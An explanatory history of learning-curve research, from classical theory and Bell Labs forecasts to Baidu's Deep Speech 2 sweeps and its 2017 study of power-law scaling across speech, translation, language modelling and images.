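# Baidu's power-law learning curves for speech, translation and vision, 2015 to 2017

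## Learning curves and power laws before 2014

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's many internal values, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the right answers in its training data. A network's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Practitioners have long expected networks to improve with more data and more parameters, but it was less clear whether anyone could predict by how much. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured the improvement. In the fullest account of that work, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found that error falls along the same kind of curve, a power law, in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Statisticians, physicists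 and engineers had already studied such curves for decades, and most of their theory predicted steeper curves.

### Learning curves, exponents and floors

A learning curve plots a model's generalization error, its error on examples it did not train on, against the amount of training data. Generalization error matters because a speech recogniser that had memorised its training recordings would score perfectly on them and could still be useless to a new speaker. Researchers estimate it on a validation set, which is held out from training. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the curve more strictly as an average over all possible training sets of a given size, since any single set can give an unusually low or high error.

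The term "learning curve" can be confusing because many people who work on neural networks use it for the error during one training run, as the network goes over the same data repeatedly. Viering and Loog call that a training curve. A single training run yields a whole training curve but only one point on a learning curve, so a learning curve takes more computation to produce.

Psychologists and industrial engineers had learning curves of their own long before. In 1936, as Novikov (2026) recounts in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of an aircraft factory's cumulative output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. That regularity is a power law. For a learning curve it takes the form

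error = α × n^β

where n is the number of training examples and β, the exponent, is negative. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(error) = log(α) + β × log(n)

which is the equation of a straight line. Anyone who plots a power law on two logarithmic axes therefore sees a line with slope β. The constant α, the intercept, moves the line up or down and leaves its slope alone. Hestness and colleagues write the slope as β_g, and it is the data exponent of the learning curve.

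The exponent β determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error by a given factor. Halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data. That is twice as much for an exponent of −1, four times as much for −0.5, and 1,024 times as much for −0.1, which for many tasks is more data than exists.

Some error remains no matter how much training data is added, because a muffled recording may fit two transcripts equally well, or a validation set may contain wrong labels. This is the irreducible error. A learning curve that includes it has the form α × n^β + γ, where n is the number of training examples and γ is the irreducible error. If α is 1, β is −0.5 and γ is 0.01, the error is 0.11 at a hundred examples, 0.02 at ten thousand and 0.011 at a million. The first hundredfold increase in data cuts the error by 82%, and the second cuts it by 45%. On logarithmic axes, the curve flattens as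 it approaches γ.

The curve can also be flat at the small-data end, where a model has too few examples to do better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues therefore sketch a typical curve as a plateau at the level of guessing, then a straight power-law section, then a second plateau at the irreducible error. Extrapolating from the slope of either plateau would give misleading predictions.

### A power law from tossing a coin

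Simple counting is enough to produce a power law. In an appendix, Hestness and colleagues analyze a learner that estimates a fair coin's probability of heads as the fraction of heads in n tosses. Its error is the distance between that fraction and the true value of one half.

With two tosses the learner sees two heads or two tails half the time, and is then off by 0.5. The other half of the time it sees one of each and is exactly right. The expected error is 0.25. For any even n, one takes each possible number of heads k, multiplies the error |k/n − 1/2| by the probability of getting k heads, and adds up the results. Most of the terms cancel and leave

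expected error = C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n tosses. (An extra toss on top of an even number is worth nothing on average: three tosses also give 0.25.) Stirling's approximation for factorials then turns the expression into roughly 1/√(2πn). That comes to about 0.040 at 100 tosses, 0.020 at 400 and 0.004 at 10,000. It is a power law with exponent −0.5 and an intercept of about 0.40, and quadrupling the data halves the error every time.

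Whether the error can shrink to zero depends on how it is measured. The learner's estimate of the probability gets better without limit as it sees more tosses, but its guesses about the next toss would still be wrong half the time, so all of the error in those guesses is irreducible.

### What theory predicted

Much of the theory for neural networks consisted of guarantees such as sample-complexity bounds, which give a number of examples that is enough to keep the error below some level, whatever the data look like. The best-known bounds use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues summarise these bounds in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. If the family contains a perfect model, the error after n training examples is at most about d/n,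 ignoring logarithmic factors, which gives a power law with exponent −1. Otherwise, the error is at most the lowest error the family can achieve plus about √(d/n), a term with exponent −0.5.

For real networks these bounds were usually loose, and often too loose to rule anything out. The VC dimension of a network is presumably close to its number of parameters, so with a million parameters and 100,000 examples d/n is about 10, and the bound limits the error rate only to 1,000%. Yet in experiments with handwritten characters, as Haussler and colleagues point out, networks had generalized well from fewer examples than they had parameters. Cohn and Tesauro (1992) tested the bounds on small networks in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* In some cases the error fell exponentially, far faster than the bound. In others it followed 1/n, with a constant close to the one in the bound.

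More fundamentally, a bound is a poor guide to a learning curve's slope because it covers the worst possible distribution of data, which, as Viering and Loog note, can differ at each sample size n. A learning curve describes one fixed problem, so it must stay under the bound but need not have the same slope.

Physicists and mathematicians using methods from statistical mechanics therefore studied the average error instead. *Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) gives the clearest result. It classifies learning machines by whether their training labels contain noise and whether the machine answers deterministically or at random.

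| Labels | Machine | Error after n examples | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Deterministic, one correct parameter setting | a/n | −1 |
| Noiseless | Deterministic, a whole region of correct settings | a/n² | −2 |
| Noisy | Deterministic | a/√n | −0.5 |
| Noisy | Stochastic | c + a/n | −1, above a floor c |

A rough argument explains the noiseless exponents. A parameter setting that is wrong on a share e of all cases has probability (1 − e)^n of making no mistakes on n examples. With a thousand examples, that probability is about 1 in 23,000 for a setting that is wrong 1% of the time, and better than 1 in 3 for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. The settings that have made no mistakes after n examples therefore have errors of around 1/n, which gives the exponent −1. If a whole region of settings is exactly right, most of the remaining settings lie inside it and make no errors.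 Only a share of about 1/n lies outside, each with an error of about 1/n, so the average error is about 1/n². Noisy labels can bring back the square-root rate from the coin example.

The calculation uses the annealed approximation, a shortcut from physics that replaces a hard-to-compute average with an easier one. Viering and Loog give an example where the exact answer is known, a straight-line boundary between two classes in the plane. The true curve is 2/(3n) and the approximation gives 1/n, so in this case the exponent is right but the constant factor is 50% too high.

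Amari went further in *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), proving that the error of any noiseless two-class machine falls as d/n, where d is now the number of adjustable parameters. Error here means cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the correct answer. The machine's architecture affects only d, so it shifts the intercept and leaves the exponent at −1. For noisy problems, Amari and Murata found in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* (1993) that generalization error falls towards a floor H₀ as H₀ + d/(2n), while training error rises towards the same floor as H₀ − d/(2n).

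These strong results depend on strong assumptions. Many require a model family that includes the true model, or far more examples than parameters, and a large network trained on speech or text may meet neither condition. Haussler and colleagues cite work in statistical physics that found exponents other than −0.5 and −1, as well as sudden drops in error that no power law describes. Still, a reader looking for an exponent in this literature around 2014 would most likely have settled on −0.5 or −1. Baidu later measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35.

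### Handwritten digits at Bell Labs

Engineers had a more practical interest in the curves. In the early 1990s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and too many candidate networks to train each one on the full set. One candidate, a modified version of its digit-reading network LeNet, would need three weeks of training, and the group had to decide whether that was worthwhile. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues pointed out that training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best can select the wrong one, because learning curves cross. The best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples may no longer be the best beyond 15,000.

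They addressed this by extrapolating from smaller training sets. They assumed that as the training set size n grows, test error falls toward a limit γ as γ + α × n^β, and training error rises toward that limit as γ − α × n^β, the same symmetry that Amari and Murata derived. The sum of the two errors is then 2γ, which is constant, and test error minus training error is 2α × n^β, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Fitting a line to each gives γ, α and β, so they could estimate where the curve would level off without training on the full dataset.

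The method worked well for a simple linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The group fitted the lines on at most 2,560 examples and extrapolated the curves from there. For the modified LeNet they had three points, and the extrapolated test error at 60,000 images was less than half that of the old network. They then trained the new network for three weeks, and the measured error agreed well with the forecast. This was one successful forecast for one network, on a task where the error was already down to a few per cent. Baidu would later propose using learning curves in much the same way, to decide what to train before starting a long training run.

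Cortes and colleagues found exponents between −0.5 and −1, as the theory predicted. But across three tasks, the harder ones, which had higher error floors, had shallower slopes, and no model they knew of explained this.

### A billion words at Microsoft

Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft Research ran an ambitious early test of the effect of more training data. They wanted a better grammar checker, and before investing in more sophisticated algorithms they decided to see whether more data would improve the existing ones. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) studied how to pick the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". This problem needs no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Banko and Brill assembled a billion words,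 a thousand times more than anyone had used on this problem, and trained four simple learning methods on increasing amounts of it. They tested the methods on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text.

Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, was still climbing at a billion words of training text. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill showed that this was easy to miss. On a linear axis, a curve that stopped at a million words, the usual size at the time, seemed to be flattening out. Yet the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best trained on one million, and a trivial method that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill concluded that the field might do better to shift time and money from algorithms to data.

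They described their curves as "log-linear", meaning that accuracy rises by a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in data. Unlike a power law in the error, this pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Hestness and colleagues later looked at the same plots and thought that the error appeared to follow a power law. As the data grew from a million to a billion words, accuracy rose from 96.24% to 98.78% for "then" and "than", and from 81.83% to 90.21% for "among" and "between". Power laws through these pairs of points would have exponents of about −0.16 and −0.09, respectively. Two points cannot establish a power law, but the improvement is far slower than an exponent of −0.5 would give.

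Banko and Brill also classified a sample of the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the nearby word that would have indicated the answer had never appeared in training, which more text could fix. In 42%, the few neighbouring words that the method looked at were not enough to determine the answer, so more text would not help without a richer model. The last 1% were errors in the newspaper itself. The error that remains on a learning curve however much data is added therefore comes partly from the model, not only from the problem.

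None of this work established a general law. The Bell Labs forecasts concerned small networks that read digits, and Banko and Brill's learners were not deep networks. Evidence on the shape of the curves was also mixed. Viering and Loog review studies of decision trees, a simpler kind of classifier. In one, a power law fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets. In another, which covered 121 datasets, an exponential fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in only 13. Nobody had taken several very different deep-learning tasks, increased the data and the size of the networks together on each, and checked whether one form of curve fitted them all. Even in 2017, Hestness and colleagues wrote that the field had yet to reach a definite conclusion on the question.

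## 2014–2015: Baidu's speech lab and the Deep Speech 2 measurements

Baidu's speech team produced the learning curve it published in 2015 as a by-product of building a speech recogniser. The team worked in Sunnyvale, California, under Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project. Baidu hired Ng as chief scientist in May 2014 to run its AI labs in Sunnyvale and Beijing, according to *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014).

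### Andrew Ng's lab in Sunnyvale

In the summer of 2014 the lab was a largely empty office, and Ng planned to fill it with 70 researchers and engineers by the end of 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). Ng wanted projects that could significantly influence the lives of at least 100 million people. Adam Coates, who had followed Ng from Stanford, led the lab, and the two hoped above all to create software that could learn without labelled examples. The lab's learning curves, however, concern learning from labelled examples, in this case speech that people had transcribed.

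MIT Technology Review reported that Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the lab and a development office on the same floor. Big Technology (2025) puts Ng's budget for researching and deploying AI at $100 million, without giving a period. The figures could both be right, since the larger one covers five years and includes the development office. Neither figure shows how much went to speech.

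Speech suited Baidu commercially. Its search engine had a microphone button, and Ng expected many of the billions of people not yet online to get online by phone and to prefer talking to typing. The lab also had a technical reason to work on speech. In a post for NVIDIA, which makes the chips the lab used, Baidu's researchers wrote that deep learning succeeds because it scales well, absorbing large amounts of data and turning them into accurate models. They expected more data to help but had not yet measured by how much.

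The lab first worked to make experiments faster. Training a new speech model could take a week or more, and Ng wanted to halve that. Coates had already shown one way to do it at Stanford. In 2013 his team there used ordinary graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once, to build a neural network that roughly matched Google Brain's for about $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost. Bryan Catanzaro, who had worked on similar systems with Coates while at Nvidia, became the lab's first employee after Ng and Coates. The team had a working speech recogniser within a few months, according to The Next Platform.

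### The first Deep Speech

*Deep Speech*, by Hannun, Case and colleagues, described Baidu's speech recogniser of the same name in December 2014. Most recognisers at the time chained together separate parts, such as hand-designed sound features, a pronunciation dictionary and a component that adapted to each speaker. Deep Speech replaced most of this chain with a single network that turned sound into letters. Its designers deliberately kept the network simple. They made only one of its five layers recurrent, meaning that it processed the sound step by step, because recurrent layers are the hardest to split across GPUs.

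That paper gave an early hint about learning curves when it compared Deep Speech with conventional recognisers on a standard test of telephone conversations. The measure was word error rate (WER), the number of words a recogniser substitutes, inserts or leaves out, divided by the number spoken. When both were trained on the same 300 hours of speech, Deep Speech had a WER of 25.9% and a conventional recogniser had 20.5%. Deep Speech reached 16.0% with 2,300 hours, while the conventional design reached only 19.9% with 2,000. Anyone choosing between the two on the smaller dataset would have picked the one that did worse with more data, the mistake Cortes and colleagues had warned about at Bell Labs.

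The comparison is loose because the 16.0% came from averaging four slightly larger networks, and the conventional recogniser's 2,000 hours did not include the original 300. A power law through Deep Speech's two points would have an exponent of about −0.24, but some of the improvement between them came from the averaging.

To get more data, Hannun and colleagues recorded 5,000 hours of people reading aloud, which brought their total to more than 7,000 hours. They also added background noise to clean recordings, using new noise on every pass through the data, so the network trained on over 100,000 hours of audio with no exact repeats. Adding noise worked well enough that it complicated the later measurements.

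### How Deep Speech 2 turns sound into text

A year later the lab had a larger system that worked in both English and Mandarin. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) lists its 34 authors alphabetically, which is why Dario Amodei comes first. He had joined the lab in November 2014 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

The input to the network is a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy a sound has at each pitch in each short slice of time. The first layers are convolutional. They slide small filters across the grid to detect local patterns, and can move several slices at a time, which leaves fewer steps for later layers. Up to seven recurrent layers follow. At each step, each one combines its new input with its own output from the previous step, so earlier sounds can affect how the network processes later ones. In most of the experiments, these layers also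 ran backwards from the end of the recording. A final layer gives a probability for every character at every step. For English, the characters are the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no character.

Training such a network is awkward because the transcripts contain the words but don't mark when each character begins. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method from 2006, handles this by accepting every possible timing. It converts a sequence of characters and blanks into text by merging repeats and then deleting the blanks. If a recording has five time steps and "–" is the blank, then "c c – a t", "c a a t –" and 26 other sequences all become "cat". CTC adds up the probabilities that the network gives to all 28. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that sum, so it falls as the network gives more probability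 to any of these sequences.

The published error rates of both systems came from combining the network with a language model, a table of how often short sequences of words occur in written text. The systems used a language model because the network often spelled words as they sound. Hannun and colleagues give the example of "bostin" for "Boston". A search procedure looked for the transcript with the best combined score from the two, adjusted for the number of words. The English language model in Deep Speech 2 was built from 250 million lines of web text, far more text than the speech transcripts contained.

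### Training in days instead of weeks

Training one Deep Speech 2 network required tens of exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), or three to six weeks on a single GPU. The lab instead used 8 or 16 GPUs for each network. With 16, it sustained about 50 teraFLOP/s, or 50 trillion operations a second, roughly half the chips' theoretical peak, and a run took three to five days. Four days at that speed is about 17 exaFLOPs, which is consistent with the total.

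Each GPU held a full copy of the network and processed its share of a batch, which usually had 512 recordings. The GPUs then added together the changes their shares called for and applied the same update to every copy. This exchange can easily become the bottleneck. With a standard communication library, eight GPUs spent more than 13 hours on it in one pass through the English data. The lab wrote its own version, which took 41 minutes. It also moved the CTC calculation from the CPU to the GPUs, saving another 95 minutes per pass. Because the copies waited for one another, runs were reproducible, which makes comparisons between them easier to trust. Amodei and colleagues found that when two identical runs differed, the cause was often a serious bug.

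This speed made it practical to run sweeps, in which researchers train a network repeatedly while changing one setting, such as the amount of data. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the hours of speech, so five runs on 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data together take about 1.8 times as long as one full run. That is five to nine days on the lab's system, compared with five to eleven weeks on one GPU.

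In Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), Greg Diamos, who was an engineer in the lab, recalls that Jesse Engel, a materials scientist by training, first showed the pattern when he swept over all the settings in the speech system. One of the resulting plots seemed to relate the system's accuracy to the amount of data and the size of the network through a simple equation. When Diamos later took charge of a group of about 40 researchers, checking that plot became its project.

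Diamos was speaking about nine years later and got some details wrong. For example, he dated the 2017 paper to 2016 and described the equation as having one parameter, when a power law has two. But the Silicon Valley AI Lab's *Deep Speech 2* poster supports the central point. Engel and a colleague, Shubho Sengupta, presented the poster, which plots WER against hours of audio and against model size. This connects Engel to the measurements but doesn't show who noticed the pattern first.

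### Error against hours of speech

For the data sweep, the lab drew random samples from its roughly 12,000-hour English training set and trained the same kind of network on each. The network had 68 million parameters in two convolutional and seven recurrent layers. Each run made up to 20 passes through its sample but usually ended early, when the error on held-out recordings stopped falling.

The lab measured WER on two development (validation) sets, which researchers consult while building a system. The regular set had 2,048 recordings, mostly of people reading aloud. The noisy set had another 2,048 from CHiME, a public competition in recognising speech in places such as buses and cafés. The slopes in the last two columns are not in the paper. Each is the exponent of the power law joining two successive points, calculated by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of their error rates by the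 logarithm of the ratio of their training hours.

| Hours of speech | Share of data | WER, regular | WER, noisy | Slope from previous row, regular | Slope from previous row, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1% | 29.23% | 50.97% | | |
| 1,200 | 10% | 13.80% | 22.99% | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 2,400 | 20% | 11.65% | 20.41% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 9.51% | 15.90% | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| 12,000 | 100% | 8.46% | 13.59% | −0.17 | −0.23 |

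Amodei and colleagues wrote that word error rate "decreases with a power law" on both sets, by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. That rate corresponds to an exponent of −0.22, so halving the error takes about 23 times as much data. They also reported a consistent gap of about 60% between the two sets, which would mean that the two curves have the same exponent but different intercepts.

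If the power law were exact, every tenfold increase in training data would cut the error by the same fraction. On the regular set, WER fell by 53% from 120 to 1,200 hours and by 39% from 1,200 to 12,000. On the noisy set, it fell by 55% and 41%. The quoted 40% fits the second increase but understates the first. The 60% gap between the noisy and regular sets holds only for the largest dataset. At the other four sizes, the noisy error was 67% to 75% higher than the regular one.

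The best straight line through all five regular points on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.27. It passes below the measurements at both ends and above them at 1,200 and 2,400 hours, as happens when points lie on a flattening curve. Still, the line stays within about 7% of the measured error over a hundredfold range of data, so the poster's term "approximate power law" is fair.

The slopes on the regular set shrink at every step, from 0.33 to 0.17 in absolute value. On the noisy set they vary irregularly after the first step, which gives some idea of how much a single run can deviate, and the lab reported only one run per size. The difference between the first and second tenfold steps appears in both columns, so it is more reliable than the further flattening between 6,000 and 12,000 hours, which appears only on the regular set.

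A power law with a floor, α × n^β + γ, fits the regular set much better. The curve of this form that passes through the measurements at 120, 1,200 and 12,000 hours has an exponent of −0.46 and a floor of 5.6%, and it comes within 0.1 percentage points of the other two measurements. This is weak evidence, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit five points closely even if it is wrong. But the exponent depends heavily on the choice of formula. It is −0.27 without a floor, well short of the −0.5 that classical theory predicts, and close to that prediction with one. Amodei and colleagues did not publish a fitted exponent or a floor.

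The choice between the two also matters for a company deciding whether to collect more speech. The rule that WER falls 40% with each tenfold increase in data predicts a WER of 5.1% at 120,000 hours and 3.0% at 1.2 million hours. The curve with a floor predicts 6.6% and 6.0%.

### Error against model size

A second sweep used all the training data and varied the size of the network. It compared the simple recurrent layers of the first sweep with gated recurrent units (GRUs), more complex layers that learn how much of their earlier state to keep.

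| Parameters | Recurrent layers | WER, regular | WER, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 million | GRU | 10.59% | 21.38% |
| 38 million | GRU | 9.06% | 17.07% |
| 70 million | GRU | 8.54% | 15.98% |
| 70 million | Simple | 8.44% | 15.09% |
| 100 million | GRU | 7.78% | 14.17% |
| 100 million | Simple | 7.73% | 13.06% |

According to the paper's caption, all the models have about 35 million parameters, which contradicts these rows. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the surrounding text covers models with up to 100 million parameters. The caption of an earlier table also ends in nearly the same words, and the networks in that table did have about 35 million parameters.

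Larger networks did better on both sets. Among the GRU networks, 5.6 times as many parameters cut WER by 27% on the regular set and by 34% on the noisy one. But the slope between neighbouring sizes is uneven (−0.21, −0.10 and −0.26 on the regular set), so these four points do not establish a power law in model size. Amodei and colleagues claimed only that performance improved consistently up to 100 million parameters.

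A network's design also had a large effect on its error. The lab compared networks that all had 38 million parameters. Going from one recurrent layer to seven and adding batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a deep network in a manageable range, brought WER down from 13.55% to 9.52%. One 38-million-parameter GRU network reached 7.79%, as good as the 100-million-parameter GRU network in the size sweep. The smaller network had five recurrent layers, while the GRU networks in the sweep had three. All the networks in the sweep also took longer steps through the audio to save memory and computing time, and predicted pairs of letters to compensate. Parameter count is therefore a useful guide to error only among networks of the same design.

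### Why the data curve bends

The curve most likely flattened because the lab used the same network for every amount of data. A network of fixed size can represent only so much, so as the data grow, it approaches its best possible performance and its learning curve levels off, even though a larger network would keep improving. Amodei and colleagues expected this, writing that model size would have to increase to fully exploit the patterns in so much speech.

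The size sweep also suggests that the network in the data sweep was probably too small for the full dataset. On that dataset, going from 70 million to 100 million parameters with simple recurrent layers cut WER by 8% on the regular set and 13% on the noisy set. The 70-million-parameter network was nearly the same size as the one in the data sweep and had almost the same error. If the 100-million-parameter result replaces the last point of the data sweep, the second tenfold increase in data cuts WER by 44% instead of 39%. That is still short of 53%, and the substitution is rough because the larger network also had an extra convolutional layer and used longer steps.

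The remaining difference may come from the small-data end of the curve. The 1% sample had about 80,000 recordings, or about 156 batches, so 20 passes gave the network about 3,100 updates, compared with more than 300,000 for the full dataset. A network of 68 million parameters may also be too large for 120 hours of speech and overfit it. Either problem would raise the error rate at 1% and make the first step look steeper than it would with a better-suited network.

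Irreducible error explains much less. Amodei and colleagues estimated that mistakes in the reference transcripts of their test sets rarely exceed 1%. Even after subtracting one percentage point from every regular error rate, the two tenfold increases in data still reduce error by different proportions, 55% and 42%. So if the floor of 5.6% is real, most of it probably comes from this network and not from the task of recognising speech. Only a sweep that chose a suitable network for each amount of data could test that, and Hestness and colleagues ran one for their 2017 speech curves.

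### What else affected the curve

The sweep measured the error of a whole speech recogniser but varied the training data only for its neural network. Every run, including the 120-hour one, used the same language model, trained on 250 million lines of text. This may have made the curve shallower. In another experiment, Amodei and colleagues found that adding the language model cut a shallow network's WER by 48%, from 27.79% to 14.39%, and a deeper network's by 36%, from 14.93% to 9.52%. If the language model also reduces error by a larger proportion for networks trained on less data, then the neural network's own error falls faster than the published curve. This remains a guess, because the two networks differed in depth and not in training data.

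Added noise is a second complication. The lab mixed noise into a random 40% of the recordings, and Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2016) specify in *End-to-End Speech Recognition in English and Mandarin* that the noise was new on every pass. A run on 120 hours of speech therefore trained on much more than 120 hours of distinct audio. With the first Deep Speech, adding noise to the same 5,000 hours of speech cut WER on noisy recordings from 28.7% to 22.6%, a 21% reduction. In the later sweep, doubling the speech from 6,000 to 12,000 hours cut it by 15%. The two figures come from different test recordings, but they suggest that artificial noise could reduce errors as much as a great deal of additional speech.

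The random samples were also more varied than a speech collection of the same size would normally be. A company with only 120 hours might have recorded a few hundred people; the standard *Wall Street Journal* collection has 80 hours from 280 speakers. A random 1% of Baidu's data included recordings of tens of thousands of people, with many accents and microphones. Amodei and colleagues suspected that such variety matters as much as the number of hours, and that plotting WER against the number of speakers would show much larger gains, but they lacked the labels to check. If they were right, a company that goes from 120 hours to 12,000 by recording new people should see its error fall faster than it did in the sweep.

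### How readers received the measurements

The data sweep took up two paragraphs and a small table in a long paper about engineering. The lab did little at the time to draw attention to the trends in the results. Amodei and colleagues kept the table and the 40% figure in the shorter version they presented at a 2016 workshop, but left out the words "power law". Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that the "very smooth trends" in this work had made a big impression.

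The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Deep Speech 2* that year. One reviewer called it an excellent applications paper without much scientific novelty. Another objected to the comparison with human transcribers. On recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, the paid online workers in Baidu's test had error rates of 5% to 8%, while an earlier study had found 1% to 2% for human listeners. Only one reviewer discussed the data sweep, finding it unsurprising that more training data helped and asking for more analysis of how the error scaled.

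## 2016–2017: How Baidu measured learning curves across four domains

The 2015 sweep covered one task, with one network and five amounts of data. Diamos thought its result was the most interesting he had seen at the lab. His group spent about a year trying to reproduce it with other speech models, images and language models, and "absolutely could not break it", as he later told Nutanix.

The lab also had a commercial motive. Baidu Research's announcement of the study, which ETF Trends republished, describes the search for better network designs as weeks or months of testing that often depend on an epiphany. The lab wanted a more reliable way to improve accuracy. Hestness (2018), in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, connected the study to products such as the speech recogniser Deep Speech 3 and the speech synthesiser Deep Voice 3, which the lab hoped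 to train with more data and computation. With a reliable learning curve, the lab could estimate in advance how much data and computation an improvement would need.

### The procedure

In each domain, Hestness and colleagues started from a network design that had recently achieved the lowest published error on a large dataset. They considered a dataset large if a hundredth or a thousandth of it would still be enough to compare designs usefully. They first reproduced the published result.

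Next they shuffled the training data and cut it into shards, random subsets that roughly double in size, starting with 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. For the models that predict the next word of a text, the full dataset had roughly a billion words, so the shards ranged from about a million words to about 400 million, or 40% of the data. They used one validation set, which shared no examples with the shards, for every shard size. A shard's size included only data that the network processed. The character-level language models, for example, cut off any sequence after 150 characters, so the rest did not count.

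They then removed most regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. One example is weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Without regularization, a network that is too large for its shard overfits, and one that is too small cannot capture the patterns in the data, so each shard has a best network size in between. They still flipped pictures and changed their brightness in the image runs, and in the translation runs they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Translation without dropout gave similar exponents.

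Hestness and colleagues started with the smallest shard, training a grid of networks with fewer layers or fewer units per layer than the original and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. They used that network's size to project which sizes to try on the next shard. For example, if the best network on the first shard had a million parameters, they might try sizes up to about two million on the second, which has twice the data. In most cases they also varied the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The best result at each shard size became one point on the learning curve.

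| Domain | Network | Training data | Error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Recurrent, with attention | Up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | Share of wrong word pieces |
| Language, by word | Recurrent, two designs | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word dataset | Cross-entropy per word |
| Language, by character | Recurrent | 0.01% to 4% of the same dataset | Cross-entropy per character |
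| Images | ResNet, a deep convolutional network | 1 to 800 pictures for each of 1,000 classes | Classification error and cross-entropy |
| Speech | Deep Speech 2 and an attention model | Up to 11,940 hours | Character error rate |

The new speech runs avoided three complications of the 2015 sweep: added noise, a separate language model correcting the output, and a single network size for every amount of data.

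### Fixed-size and composite curves

Hestness and colleagues first measured translation learning curves with the network's size held fixed. They trained a network of 17 million parameters and another of 48 million on every shard, repeated the runs with different random starting points, and used the median result. A power law plus a constant, α × n^β + γ, fitted both curves with a typical error of less than 0.6%. The constant γ is the error level at which the network runs out of capacity, and it may be far above the task's irreducible error.

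In speech, this flattening came later for larger networks. A Deep Speech 2 network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the best results with much more audio than that.

A composite learning curve uses the best network at each amount of data. It stays straight over a longer range than a single network's curve, because a larger network replaces a smaller one when the smaller one's curve levels off. Hestness and colleagues used composite curves for the rest of the study, since engineers who collect more data usually train a larger network on it.

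The exponents of the two kinds of curve are not comparable. For translation, the fixed-size curves had exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, while the composite curve had one of only about −0.13, even though its errors are the lowest at every amount of data. The reason is that a fixed-size exponent describes only the part of the error above γ. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the whole curve at error ε is

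slope = β × (ε − γ) / ε

An exponent of −0.36 produces a slope of −0.18 if γ makes up half of the error, and a slope of −0.13 if γ makes up 64%.

The composite fits had no constant term, which is a weakness if the task has an error floor. Viering and Loog consider a constant necessary for any challenging real-world problem. Baidu's researchers also expected such floors, but according to their announcement in ETF Trends, they had reached one only on toy problems. However, a floor can make a curve shallower long before the curve looks flat, as the 2015 speech results suggest. The composite exponents are therefore best read as slopes over the range that Baidu measured.

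### Choosing an error metric

The exponent also depends on how one measures error. If an error falls as n^−0.3, its square falls as n^−0.6, which is also a straight line on logarithmic axes but twice as steep. Other conversions do not preserve the straight line. Researchers often rate language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy. If each doubling of the data cuts cross-entropy by 10%, from 4 to 3.6 and then to 3.24, perplexity falls from 54.6 to 36.6 and then to 25.5. Perplexity does not follow a power law here, because it drops by 33% at the first doubling and 30% at the second, and a power law would give equal percentage drops.

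Hestness and colleagues reported error as a sum or simple average of the distance between each prediction and the right answer, and found that this choice seemed to affect how predictable the learning curves were. The networks were often trained on a different measure. For example, the translation network was trained to reduce cross-entropy, but its learning curve shows the share of word pieces it got wrong.

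In image classification, the exponent depended on how error was measured. It was −0.31 when only the network's first guess counted, and −0.49 when any of its first five guesses could be right. Hestness and colleagues point out that the five-guess error is not a true distance and may behave like a product of several distances. Multiplying power laws adds their exponents, which could produce a steeper slope. A difference in exponent between two domains may therefore be partly due to their different error metrics.

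### Fifty years of GPU time

The study used roughly 50 years of GPU time, equivalent to running 50 GPUs continuously for a year. Its longest training runs took six weeks.

Most of this computation probably went to the largest shards. Training computation grows roughly with the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters. If both double from one shard to the next, each run takes four times as much computation as the one before, and all the smaller shards together add only a third to the computation for the largest. A thorough search therefore takes little computation on small shards but a great deal on large ones. Ten six-week runs take more than a year of machine time.

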